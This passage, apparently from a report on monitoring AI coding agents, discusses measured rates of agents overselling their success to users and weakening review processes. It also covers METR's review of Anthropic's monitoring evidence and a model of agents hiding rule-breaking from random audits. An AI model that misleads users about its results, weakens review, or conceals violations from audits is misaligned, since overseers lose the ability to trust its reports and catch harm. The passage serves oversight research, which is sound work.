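An operator who knew from another source how common harm was could calculate the number of misses by subtracting the catches from the total. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce tried to measure how common harm is among coding agents, using a language model as the judge. It looked for the weakening of review processes, which is the source of the 1.9% base rate used earlier, and for overselling, in which an agent misleads the user about its success. Transluce puts severe cases of each behaviour at around 2% of sessions.

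Those rates come only from the public SWE-chat sessions, which make up about 5,000 of the 8,600. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of these public sessions. In about 3,600 of Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% for overselling and 0.0% for weakening review.

A difference that large makes using a base rate from another dataset very risky. Suppose an operator has 100,000 sessions and a monitor that has caught 90 cases of severe overselling. The SWE-chat rate implies about 1,800 cases and a miss rate of 95%, while the rate from Transluce's own sessions implies about 100 cases and a miss rate of 10%.

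The rates also depend on the judge's errors. Transluce refined its instructions to the judge with particular care to avoid false alarms among severe cases, which may have made the judge miss some severe cases. An operator would do better to run a similar judge on a random sample of their own traffic and have people check it for both false alarms and misses. For harm as rare as in the running example, though, that check would again mean reading tens of thousands of sessions.

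### Evidence that has to rule out hidden harm

These gaps matter most when a developer relies on monitoring to argue that its agents are safe. METR examined such an argument from Anthropic in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards would stop them.

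METR judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assessed the evidence but didn't measure the miss rate. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change.

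Miss rates measured on ordinary failures may not hold for agents that try to avoid notice. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model of an agent that decides whether to break a rule and how hard to try to hide it. In their model, more frequent audits deter some agents but lead those that still break the rule to hide it better, so the chance of catching them can fall.

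They conclude that even rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't find out in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty can be made large enough. If an agent can erase the evidence and still gain overall, no audit rate or penalty will deter every type.

If an operator who reads unflagged sessions at random starts finding fewer harmful episodes, there may therefore be fewer of them, or they may be better hidden. The first explanation is more likely if the operator chooses which sessions to read only after they have ended and keeps the logs where agents can't alter them.
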